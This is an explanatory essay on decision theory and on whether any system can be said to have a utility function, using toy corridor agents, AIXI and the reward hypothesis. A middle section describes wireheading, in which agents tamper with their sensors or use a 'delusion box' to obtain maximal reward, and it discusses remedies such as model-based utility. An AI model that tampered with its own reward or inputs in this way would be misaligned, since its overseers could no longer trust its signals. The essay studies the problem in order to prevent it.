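# Whether real-world agents have utility functions, and the case for starting with toy agents

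## What a utility function is

A utility function assigns a real number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that an agent prefers. The agent is whatever does the choosing, usually a person. Researchers also apply the same mathematics to firms and animals, and programmers write utility functions directly into software.

In software, a utility function is easy to identify. Someone who builds a simulated robot that collects coins on a small grid can point to the line of source code that gives each coin its value. It is far less clear what the corresponding numbers would be for a mouse in a maze, although it seems natural to say that the mouse wants cheese and fears cats, because it runs towards cheese and away from the smell of a cat. The numbers might be in its brain, or they might only be a convenient summary of where it runs. People raise the same difficulty, even though they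 can talk about what they want.

An attribution function would be a rule that takes a description of any system and returns the utility function that the system has. Whether such a rule could exist depends partly on what it means to "have" a utility function. That phrase can express two claims that are easily confused, and the mathematics behind the concept supports one but does not address the other.

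### From money to utility

Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* traces the idea back to Blaise Pascal's letters to Pierre Fermat about gambling. Pascal in effect proposed valuing a gamble at its average payout. Some gambles have an infinite average payout, such as one that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, $4 with probability 1/8 and so on without end. Each possible prize adds half a dollar to the average, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each answered that people should care about the utility of their total wealth, which grows more slowly than the wealth itself. Bernoulli took utility to be the logarithm of wealth, which makes the gamble worth $2 to a player who owns nothing else.

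Bernoulli's function was the same for everybody and covered only money. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover an individual's utility function, over outcomes of any kind, from that person's preferences between pairs of options. As Buchak points out, the person doesn't have to be able to find the function by introspection.

### Preferences, lotteries and numbers

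A utility function starts from a preference ordering, which ranks options from worst to best and allows ties. If there are finitely many options and the ranking has no gaps or cycles, one can always assign each option a number so that better options get higher numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls the result an ordinal utility function, and its numbers show only the order of the options.

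An agent that faces uncertainty needs more than a ranking of outcomes. *Values*, a page from a wiki on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), gives the example of an agent that can go left, which leaves the world as it is, or right, which makes it either better or worse. Ranking the three outcomes is not enough to decide which way to go, because the choice depends on how much better or worse the world would be. Averaging ordinal numbers does not help either, because they record only the order of the outcomes. An even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Relabeling the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second average to 5, so the second gamble now ranks higher even though nothing about the agent has changed.

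Von Neumann and Morgenstern get the missing information from lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a woman at a fair can win a bicycle (A), a radio (B) or a pencil (C), and likes them in that order. She can choose either the radio for certain or a ticket that gives her the bicycle with some probability and otherwise the pencil. With a 99% chance of the bicycle she takes the ticket, and with a 5% chance she takes the radio. At some probability in between, say 70%, she likes both options equally. If we set the utility of C at 0 and the utility of A at 1, the ticket has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Since she likes the radio as much as this ticket, B also has a utility of 0.7.

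The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the scale ran from 10 for the pencil to 30 for the bicycle, the radio would be at 24, still 70% of the way up. On either scale, the step from pencil to radio is 7/3 times the step from radio to bicycle, and that ratio is the new information from the lottery question.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The procedure takes for granted that the woman has a switching point and that her answers about different tickets fit together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out what her preferences must be like for this to hold. In the usual modern form there are four conditions, or axioms:

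- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, this stays true when both come mixed with the same chance of some third thing C.

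Continuity rules out prizes so good, or disasters so bad, that no probability is small enough to offset them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that many people who believe they would never risk death for $10 would still cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny chance of being killed. Independence lets the agent ignore whatever two lotteries have in common, and it is the axiom that people most famously break.

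The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery that gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

One half of the proof repeats the exchange at the fair for every outcome. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, so there is a best and a worst. Continuity guarantees that each outcome in between is exactly as good as a lottery with some chance of the best outcome and the worst otherwise. That chance becomes the outcome's utility. Independence then lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent ticket. For example, an even chance of the bicycle or the radio becomes a 50% chance of the bicycle plus a 50% chance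 of a ticket that has a 70% chance of the bicycle. The total chance of the bicycle is 85%, which is also the lottery's expected utility. Every lottery reduces to a single chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does so through expected utility. Buchak concludes that the zero point of the scale is not a real fact about the agent. Comparing two people's utilities also requires further assumptions, because two visitors to the fair might give identical answers to every question about tickets while one longs for the bicycle and the other barely cares. An attribution function could therefore return at most a family of utility functions that differ in scale and zero point. This ambiguity is harmless, since every function in the family ranks all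 lotteries the same way.

The theorem's completeness axiom matters more when the agent is an animal or a machine. If "prefers" just means "would choose", the axiom holds automatically, because an agent faced with two options ends up doing something. A mouse at a fork, for example, goes left or right. If a preference is instead a judgement that one option is better, completeness is a substantial assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that anyone must be able to compare, say, making two more people literate with letting two more people live to sixty.

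The other feature is that the lotteries have given probabilities. A mountaineer who wonders whether the weather will hold has to judge the probability herself. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to such cases. In his theory an agent has preferences over acts, where an act specifies an outcome for every possible condition of the world. If these preferences satisfy his longer set of axioms, they fix a unique probability function, which represents the agent's beliefs, and a utility function that is unique in the same sense as before. Savage's agent must rank every possible assignment of outcomes to conditions, including an "act" that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody can perform that act, so no record of what an agent has done could contain all the preferences that the theorem uses.

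### Two claims in one phrase

These proofs don't refer to anything inside the agent. The radio's 0.7 is the odds at which the woman would swap it for a ticket, and the theorem guarantees that such numbers will be consistent with one another if her preferences obey the axioms. An observer can then describe her choices as maximising some function. The claim that part of her computes this function and uses it to choose needs a different kind of evidence.

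Two programs could make the coin-collecting robot move identically. The first stores a value for each kind of coin, calculates the expected total for every available move and takes the move with the highest. The second stores a long table with one move for each situation, which an engineer copied from the first program's behaviour. "It maximises the value of the coins it collects" describes both robots equally well, but only the first contains the function. If the engineer doubled the stored value of gold coins, the first robot would change its route wherever the extra value changed which move had the highest total. The table has no entry for the value of gold, so the engineer would have to rewrite it row by row to produce the same change. On a new map, the first program could still calculate its moves, but the table would have no entries for the new situations.

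Philosophers and economists have argued over a similar distinction for decades. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic reading, on which they merely represent preferences. Philosophers mostly hold the first and economists the second. Buchak separates two questions: whether preferences define utility or only reveal it, and whether utility corresponds to anything psychological, such as strength of desire. Answering the first need not answer the second. A functionalist, who identifies mental states by the job they do, can hold that utility gets its meaning at least partly from its role in preference and is still real.

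In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) make the fullest case for realism. They compare utilities with electrons, which nobody observes directly but physicists accept because their best theories need them. They argue that the best theories of economic choice need preferences and beliefs in the same way. They also argue that identical choices can have different explanations. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest would take the largest apple at home. Offered a bowl of three, the guest takes the medium one, but takes the small one if the largest has gone. No ranking of apples by size produces both choices. The guest may have an elaborate preference over apples in their social setting, or may be following a rule of politeness. Dietrich and List hold that there can be a fact about which explanation is right, and that further evidence, such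 as what the guest reports or does in new situations, can help to find it. Following the decision theorist Peter Wakker, they call a model "paramorphic" if it matches only the choices and "homeomorphic" if it also matches the process behind them.

Dietrich and List's conclusion is weaker than the claim that some part of the agent computes utilities. They define mental states by the role they play for the agent, and they reject the programme of replacing them with brain processes. A mouse might have preferences in this sense even if no anatomist could find cells that store its utilities. Their argument also starts from the theories of human choice that economists already regard as their best. To apply it to a mouse or a neural network, someone would first have to produce a theory of comparable standing.

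Others resist even the weaker conclusion. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that those who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should still treat the preferences in their models as behavioural. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) contend that theorems that derive probabilities and utilities from preferences cannot serve as the foundations of decision theory. *Values* holds that most agents have no genuine utility function and represent their goals in some other way. This is compatible with the theorem, which doesn't require the function to be represented inside the agent.

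### Terms for agents that act over time

A visit to the fair ends with one draw, but robots, mice and people act repeatedly. The standard vocabulary for describing repeated action comes largely from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from numerical feedback.

The environment is whatever lies outside the agent and responds to its actions. A state is a description of the environment at one moment, such as the position of every object on a grid. A history is the full sequence of what happens, or of what the agent observes and does. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation it can meet. The robot's long table is a policy written out in full.

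A reward function gives a number at each step, and the agent aims to make their sum large. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Suppose a mouse can eat a crumb worth 6 now, which ends the run, or walk on and reach cheese worth 10 three steps later. With γ = 0.9, the cheese is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 at the start, so the better policy is to walk on. With γ = 0.8, it is worth only 5.12, so eating the crumb is better.

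A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. Most of the simulated worlds in this field have this form.

The discounted sum assigns a number to each whole history, so it is a utility function. Its domain, the set of things it ranks, consists of histories. Other utility functions rank single states, observations or actions. Some utility functions over histories cannot be derived from any reward on states. Suppose cheese is worth 10 to a mouse that has never touched the red tile and nothing to one that has. No reward that depends only on position can reproduce this, but a reward on states can if the state also records whether the mouse has touched the tile.

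Anyone who infers a utility function from behaviour has to choose among many candidates, and people often do this with a simplicity prior, a probability distribution that favours hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Typically, a hypothesis that takes n bits to write down gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so a hypothesis ten bits shorter than another is 1,024 times as probable before any evidence comes in. The length depends on the language used to write the hypothesis.

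## How agents with utility functions are built in toy environments

A toy environment is a small simulated world whose designer has written all the rules. The designer can therefore give an agent a utility function and calculate exactly how it will behave. The designer first fixes the states, the actions and the transition rule, which gives the next state for each state and action. The designer then specifies what the agent observes, its utility function, and a model of the environment that lets it predict the results of its actions. The last step is to compute the policy with the highest expected utility.

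### A corridor with two exits

A row of five cells is enough to show every step. The cells are numbered 0 to 4, and the agent starts in cell 1. It can move one cell left or right at a time. Reaching cell 0 or 4 ends the episode, which is the usual name for a single run. The agent sees the number of the cell it is in.

The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 0 and 3 for reaching cell 4. A reward received on step k is multiplied by g^(k−1), where g is the discount factor. The utility function therefore ranks histories by when they reach an end as well as which end they reach. Walking straight to cell 4 has higher utility than wandering first, and a history that never reaches an end has zero utility. The agent's model is an exact copy of the transition rule.

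The left exit is one step from cell 1, so going left is worth 1. The right exit is three steps away, so going right is worth 3g². With g = 0.9 that comes to 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, and the agent goes right. With g = 0.5 it comes to 0.75, and the agent goes left. The two routes are equally good when 3g² = 1, so the agent's choice changes at g = 1/√3, or about 0.577.

The agent's choices also depend on what it can see. Suppose g is still 0.5, but the episode starts in cell 1 or cell 3 with equal probability and the agent can't see the cell numbers. Always going right is worth 3 from cell 3 and 0.75 from cell 1, an average of 1.875. The best plan that begins with a step to the left is worth 1 from cell 1. From cell 3, the agent would infer that it was in cell 2 because the episode hadn't ended, and turn back. That is worth 0.75, so the plan averages 0.875. The agent therefore goes right even when it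 starts in cell 1, where an agent with the same utility function would go left if it could see the cell numbers.

### Working backwards

Comparing routes by hand works in the corridor because so few routes are sensible. The general method starts from the end of the episode and works back. Suppose the agent has n steps left. The value of a cell is the highest utility it can still obtain from there, counted from the present step. For each action, the agent adds the payment on arrival to g times the value of the next cell with n − 1 steps left, and it takes the action with the larger total. The end cells have no further value, because the episode is over. With g = 0.9 the values are:

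| Steps left | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (left) | 0 (either) | 3 (right) |
| 2 | 1 (left) | 2.7 (right) | 3 (right) |
| 3 or more | 2.43 (right) | 2.7 (right) | 3 (right) |

With one step left, the agent can collect a payment only from a cell next to an exit. With two steps left, going right from cell 2 leads to cell 3, which is worth 3 with one step left, so the move is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Going left is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With three steps left, going right from cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, which is more than the 1 for going left. Further steps don't change these values, so the best policy is to go right from every cell. With g = 0.5, the same calculation gives cells 1, 2 and 3 values of 1, 1.5 and 3, and the agent goes left from cell 1 but right from the other two.

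The rule that links each value to the next is called the Bellman equation. When an action can have several results, the agent averages over them. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions: a safe one with a reward of 1, and a risky one with a reward of 2 but an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. If a reward on step t is multiplied by 1/2ᵗ, the agent does better by always choosing the safe action, which has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, than by always choosing the risky one, which has a value of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

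### When the agent does not know its environment

The corridor agent had a perfect model because the designer copied it from the rules. The designer could also have made the agent uncertain. Suppose it assigns probability p to cell 4 yielding 3, and otherwise expects the cell to yield nothing. With g = 0.9, going right is now worth 2.43p. If p is below about 0.41, this is less than 1, the value of going left, so the agent goes left, although its utility function and corridor are unchanged.

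Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes an agent designed to start with no specific knowledge of its environment and still act as well as possible. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's utility is the sum of its rewards over its lifetime. If the agent knew a deterministic environment completely, it could check every possible behaviour and pick the best, but Hutter remarks that this unrealistic assumption has "trivialized everything".

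For an environment with known probabilities, the agent works backwards as in the corridor, but with whole histories in place of cells:

V(h) = max over actions a of Σₓ P(x | h, a) × [r(x) + V(hax)]

Here h is the history so far, x is a possible input, r(x) is the reward in it, and hax is the history with the new action and input added. V is zero once the agent's lifetime is over. The agent maximises over actions and averages over inputs because it controls only its actions. With two actions and two possible inputs per cycle, there are more than a million histories of ten cycles. In the corridor, the cell number contains everything from the past that matters for the future, so three values are enough. Hutter's agent can't rely on such a summary, and none of its states ever recurs.

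To handle an unknown environment, Hutter replaces P with a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by a simplicity prior on their programs. The resulting agent, AIXI, rules out environments that conflict with its inputs and maximises expected reward over those that remain.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but other agents can do better in individual environments. AIXI cannot be run because it is not computable. Hutter also constructed a computable version that outperforms every agent whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t time per cycle, but this version needs time of the order t × 2ˡ. For programs of 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰.

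AIXI also depends on its prior more than its early descriptions suggested. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as complete and essentially uniquely defined, unlike Bayesian statistics, which leaves the choice of prior open. But many priors count as universal, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that some of them stop AIXI from ever converging on the best behaviour. Such a prior can make the agent stick to an arbitrary policy as long as that policy yields a tolerable reward. Something similar could happen in the corridor over many episodes. If the designer sets p low enough, the agent always takes the left exit, so it never sees cell 4 or gets the evidence that would correct its belief. A known remedy is to make the agent explore, for example by sometimes acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs. This makes the outcome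 less sensitive to the prior, but exploration is another choice the designer has to make.

### Where the utility function can sit

AIXI's utility function is the sum of the numerical rewards it receives from its environment. Hutter chose this design because he expected people to be the agent's environment and to decide what counts as good. A practical advantage is that the agent needs no description of the goal, since whoever controls the reward can judge a chess game or a drawing and send a number.

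Alternatively, the designer can write a function that scores the agent's observations. A corridor agent with a camera could assign 3 to the first image of the number 4 and 1 to the first image of the number 0. It would need no reward signal, and in the corridor it would behave exactly like an agent that received one.

Both designs have a weakness if the agent can interfere with its own inputs. Suppose a third action in cell 1 tampers with the sensor and ends the episode. For an agent with a reward signal, tampering makes the input register a reward of 3 on the first step. Walking to cell 4 is worth only 2.43, so the agent tampers. The agent with the camera can also get 3, by covering the lens with a sticker that shows a 4. Researchers often call this behaviour wireheading, after experiments in which animals stimulated their own brains through electrodes.

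*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the problem with two quantities. The inner reward is what the true state of the environment merits, and the observed reward is what the agent receives. A state-dependent "self-delusion function" maps the inner reward to the observed reward. In a corridor without tampering, the two rewards are equal. After the agent tampers, the observed reward is 3 although the inner reward is 0. An agent that maximises observed reward has no reason to prefer the state without tampering.

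Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite what it observes. They concluded that a reward-maximising agent would use the box, because it would get the top reward of 1 on every step with the box but average below 1 without it. They reached the same conclusion about agents that seek a goal defined by their observations and agents that try to predict their observations correctly, but not about agents that seek knowledge, which would not use it consistently. Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, despite their formal style.

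His alternative is to define utility in terms of the agent's model of the world. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history, then scores the state of the modelled environment. In the corridor, this function would assign 3 to being in cell 4. The agent predicts from its model that after the sticker goes on, the camera will show a 4 but the agent will still be in cell 1. The sticker is therefore worth nothing, so the agent walks right, which is worth 2.43. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) again recommends model-based functions as the way to avoid self-delusion.

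A model-based utility function is formally a function of the agent's history, because the agent builds its model from that history. The history contains the agent's actions as well as its inputs, so the function can depend on more than inputs, even though the agent knows the world only through them. For example, "put on a sticker, then saw a 4" is a different history from "went right three times, then saw a 4". A function that depends only on images has to score the two 4s alike, while a model-based function can discount the first because, according to the model, the sticker produced it.

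The remedy depends on the accuracy of the agent's model. If the model did not include the fact that stickers block cameras, the agent would infer that it had reached cell 4. The designer must also specify which part of the model the utility function refers to. This is easy when the designer wrote the model and labelled a variable "cell", but much harder when the agent learned its own model.

### When a ranking of histories is a sum of rewards

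The corridor's utility function is a discounted sum, but a designer could assign numbers to histories in many other ways. Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI can only maximise an external reward, and extend it to a much wider class of utility functions over histories. The environment then doesn't have to send rewards.

Wyeth and Hutter cannot allow every utility function, because some well-defined ones have no best policy. In one of their examples, an agent receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step on which it first takes a certain action. Acting on step 2 gives 0.5, and acting on step 100 gives 0.99. Whichever step the agent plans to act on, it would do better to wait one more, but if it waits forever it gets nothing. To exclude such cases, Wyeth and Hutter require continuity, which here means that histories that agree for long enough must have nearly equal utilities. The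 waiting example breaks this requirement because two histories that both begin with a million steps of waiting can have utilities of 0 and nearly 1. In the corridor, discounting makes the utility function continuous. With g = 0.9, everything that happens after step 50 can change the total by less than 0.016.

Reinforcement learning uses only sums of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that such sums are enough for everything we mean by goals and purposes, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether he is right depends on what "goals" and "purposes" mean. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a preference ordering over histories and over lotteries whose prizes are histories.

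If the preference ordering satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it has a utility function u, and one can always write u as a sum of rewards, one for each step. The reward for a step is the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. When the rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving u. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so calculating it may require remembering the whole history.

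A Markov reward depends only on the latest observation and action, and it is the standard kind in reinforcement learning. Bowling and colleagues show that it requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and any two histories A and B. Putting t in front of both must multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, and the factor may depend on t but not on A or B:

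u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

In the corridor, one exit is worth 2 more than the other when each is one step away. With a discount factor of g = 0.9, adding a step with no reward before both exits reduces the difference to 1.8.

To get rewards from the equation, let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. The equation becomes u(t, then A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A). If we call u(t) the reward for step t, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying the equation repeatedly to the rest gives a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so the five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward. They can state the fifth without mentioning utility, by requiring the agent to be indifferent between suitable lotteries.

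The mouse that loses interest in cheese after touching a red tile shows how the axiom can fail. If cheese is all it cares about, a discount of 0 on the red tile works, because this removes the value of everything that follows. But suppose the mouse also likes water, worth 5, and the tile doesn't affect its thirst. Then no single discount factor works, because touching the tile reduces the difference in value between cheese and nothing from 10 to 0, which requires γ = 0, but leaves the difference between water and nothing at 5, which requires γ = 1.

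In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed that a designer who knows which policies are acceptable cannot always find a Markov reward that makes exactly those policies the best. Their simplest counterexample is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. The four acceptable policies are going always up, always down, always left and always right, and no Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy.

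A smaller case shows why reward can't express such tasks. Suppose an agent visits two states in turn and can choose red or blue in each. The task is to use red in one state and blue in the other, in either order. If a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, then red and blue are both optimal in each state. Choosing red in both states is therefore also optimal, although it fails the task. Bowling and colleagues trace this limitation to their fifth axiom. The agent should prefer blue after red and red after blue, but a discount factor can shrink but not reverse the difference between two histories.

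These tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward existed for each set. They drew 200 sets per setting, and in nearly all settings some sets had no such reward. Sets with less similar policies were less likely to have one. To check a set, they used an efficient algorithm that searches for a reward that gives all the acceptable policies equal value, and more value than any unacceptable policy that differs from one of them by a single action. The algorithm finds such a reward whenever one exists.

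An agent with such a task can still have a utility function, which assigns 1 to histories in which the agent used different colours in the two states and 0 to the others. The task lacks a Markov reward, but the designer can usually supply one by adding memory to the state, as with the red tile. Here the state would record the last colour, and the agent would earn the reward for changing colour.

Abel and colleagues found another problem that is harder to fix in this way. Sometimes one reward expresses a task in one environment and a different reward expresses it in another, but no single reward expresses it in both. A reward function that fits an agent in one toy world may therefore describe the agent's goal only in that world.

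Some goals already violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Consider a courier company that wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the chance of damage to at most 10%. It prefers a route that earns $10 with no risk to one that earns $20 with a 20% chance of damage. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the courier goes out. The riskier route then has a 10% chance of damage and earns $10 on average, while the safe route earns only $5 on average, so the company prefers the riskier one. This reversal violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that the reward hypothesis does not cover rewards with constraints.

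Several rewards together can express more than a single number can. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards can pick out that set. Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra expressive power always requires giving up at least one axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts Sutton's hypothesis should recognize that a reward function can encode only goals that a person can always compare and measure on a common scale. A designer can choose to adopt that restriction, but whether an animal or a person meets it is a factual question.

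### What the designer has stipulated

Before the corridor agent takes its first step, the designer makes four choices that the cells and the transition rule do not determine.

The first is the agent-environment boundary. The designer has assigned the cell number to the environment and the rule for choosing a move to the agent, and lets only an observation and a move pass between them. Hutter builds the same division into AIXI by giving the agent and the environment separate working memories, neither of which the other can access. Dovetail's *Ideal agent*, a wiki page by a research group in agent foundations, lists this strict separation as one of AIXI's assumptions. No event in the corridor can damage the agent's policy, because the policy is not in any cell. Even the sticker required an extra action that reached across the boundary to the sensor. An agent that is itself a pattern in a cellular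 automaton has no such boundary.

The designer also chose the domain of the utility function. The designer could assign the numbers 1 and 3 to reward signals, camera images or cells, and the agent would behave the same way in the original corridor in all three cases. The choice affected the agent's behavior only when tampering was possible. For goals set by a designer, Bowling and colleagues also allow rewards to depend on what the designer observes, which may be more than the agent observes.

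The agent also needs beliefs. In the corridor these were a copy of the rules or a probability p, and in AIXI they are a universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter point out that even a complete prior leaves the designer with a decision. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing output partway through a history, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. The usual interpretation is that the agent dies at that point and keeps the rewards it has already collected. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the missing predictions as ignorance instead, and they study an agent that then assumes the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the two interpretations give the same value. If rewards can be negative, the values differ because death spares the agent further losses. Under the death interpretation, an agent that can only receive negative rewards may do best by ending its own life.

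Finally, the designer decides how rational the agent is. The backward calculation finds the exact maximum, and the agent carries out the resulting plan without error. Dovetail reserves the term "utility maximizer" for an algorithm that maximizes utility by construction, not a system whose choices merely fit the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. A designer can also build a less capable agent. If it looks only two steps ahead, for example, its calculation from cell 1 doesn't reach cell 4. With g = 0.9 it then leaves by the left exit, as a perfect planner with g = 0.5 would.

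## Reading desires off an arbitrary system, and why some utility function always fits

We know what the agent in the corridor wants because its designer wrote it down. An attribution function would have to work from only a description of a system. It would return either a utility function and its domain or "none", which seems the natural answer for a rock.

The description of the system might be its policy. The two coin-collecting robots have the same policy, so a rule that takes policies must give them the same utility function. A rule that takes programs could give them different ones. The most ambitious rule would take the physical state of a region at one moment, such as the position and motion of every particle in a cubic metre of meadow at noon. If a mouse were asleep there, the rule would have to identify the mouse, its inputs and outputs, and what it wants, even though it is doing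 nothing at that moment.

A rule for reading desires off an arbitrary system would be useful to preference utilitarians, who hold that the right action is the one that best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected. They need to know which things have preferences and what those preferences are. Many people who work on AI want machines to learn what humans value, and human behaviour is the most plentiful evidence of that. Both groups need answers that deserve to be acted on, and a neat summary of what the system did is not enough.

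### Three ways to be ill-defined

A rule can be ill-defined because it gives no answer for some inputs. For example, "Who is her eldest brother?" has no answer if she has no brothers. Similarly, a rule that infers utilities from choices between lotteries gives no answer for a rock, because a rock can't choose between lotteries.

A rule for reading desires off a system can also assign it more than one utility function, just as the equation x² = 9 has two solutions, 3 and −3. This is harmless if the functions differ only in scale and zero point. But if they rank outcomes differently, someone who wants to help the system get what it wants would favor different outcomes depending on which function they used.

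Finally, the answer can depend on an arbitrary choice. Which house is third on a street depends on which end we count from, and nothing about the street makes either end the right place to start. The same problem can arise when many utility functions fit a system. People often add a tie-breaking rule, such as "take the simplest utility function", to get a single answer, but that answer then depends on the choice of rule and is only as well justified as that choice.

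Being ill-defined is different from being hard to compute. The number of grains of sand on a beach at noon is definite, though nobody will ever count them. AIXI has an exact definition, though no computer can run it. If an attribution function were well defined but hard to compute, researchers could look for approximations, but if the rule is ill-defined, there is nothing to approximate.

### Dennett's intentional stance

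The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we assume that it works as designed. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, given its needs or purpose. Then we predict that it will do whatever serves those desires in light of those beliefs.

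We could suppose that a stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth and believes that straight down is the quickest way. This correctly predicts that it will fall when dropped, but the law of gravity predicts that too, and also how fast. The stance does slightly better with a thermostat. "It wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the room is at 18" predicts that the heating will come on. A one-line description of the design predicts the same thing, and can't mislead us into thinking that the thermostat has moods.

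A chess computer is different because hardly anyone could predict its next move from the voltages in its chips, and few people could do so by tracing its program. But a player who takes the intentional stance, assuming that the machine knows the rules and wants to win, can predict at once that it will take an undefended queen. On Dennett's view, this kind of success justifies talk of beliefs and desires. He drew no sharp line between thermostats and people. He compared the self to a centre of gravity, which physicists need even though no one can find it by taking an object apart.

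A realist about desires thinks that what a system wants is a further fact, which an attribution can get wrong even if it predicts the system's behavior. In one well-known objection to Dennett, a robot behaves exactly as a man called Jones does, but it has no thoughts, only a chip that controls its movements. Under the intentional stance, we attribute the same beliefs and desires to both. A realist would say that the attribution to the robot is false. Dennett denied that a robot could match Jones in every respect and still have no mind.

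The disagreement extends to very simple machines. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) notes that some work, including a standard AI textbook, counts thermostats as agents, while philosophers such as Fred Dretske hold that a thermostat at most behaves like one. The paper sets the question aside and asks what it takes for a system to behave as if it had goals and beliefs.

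Realism gives an attribution function a right answer to find, though that answer may lie inside the system, where a policy doesn't reveal it. Dennett's view makes the evidence easier to get, but it relies on usefulness, which depends on who is predicting. An observer who could track every particle in the chess computer would gain nothing from supposing that the computer wants to win. Dennett replied that such an observer would still miss a real pattern in the behaviour. If so, we need a definition of the pattern that excludes the stone, and the obvious candidate is maximising a utility function.

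### The triviality argument

That candidate excludes nothing. The argument is short:

1. A utility function over histories may assign any real number to any history.
2. A system maximises a utility function if no history it could have produced has a higher utility than the one it did produce.
3. Take the history that the system produced. The function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to all others is a utility function, by premise 1.
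4. No history has a utility above 1, so by premise 2 the system maximises this function.
5. A system has every utility function that it maximises.

So every system has a utility function. Suppose a rock lies on a beach for a year, warms up on sunny days and rolls over in a storm in March. The rock perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to exactly that history and 0 to every other possible history.

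The mathematics of the first four steps is hard to fault. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms only require an agent's preferences to be consistent with each other, and preferences over whole histories rarely conflict. Suppose a shopper with an apple pays a penny to swap it for a cherry, another penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. If her preferences are about fruit, they are circular and have cost her three pence, but if they are about histories, she may like the history with three swaps best. Amartya Sen's dinner guest can be consistent in the same way, because "the medium apple when a larger one was there" can count as a different outcome from "the medium apple".

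Whether to accept step 5 depends on what it means to have a utility function. Someone who treats utilities as just a way to represent choices may accept it, and a realist about utilities will not. But even if we reject step 5, we can't use the fact that a system maximises some utility function as evidence that it has one, because every possible system maximises some utility function.

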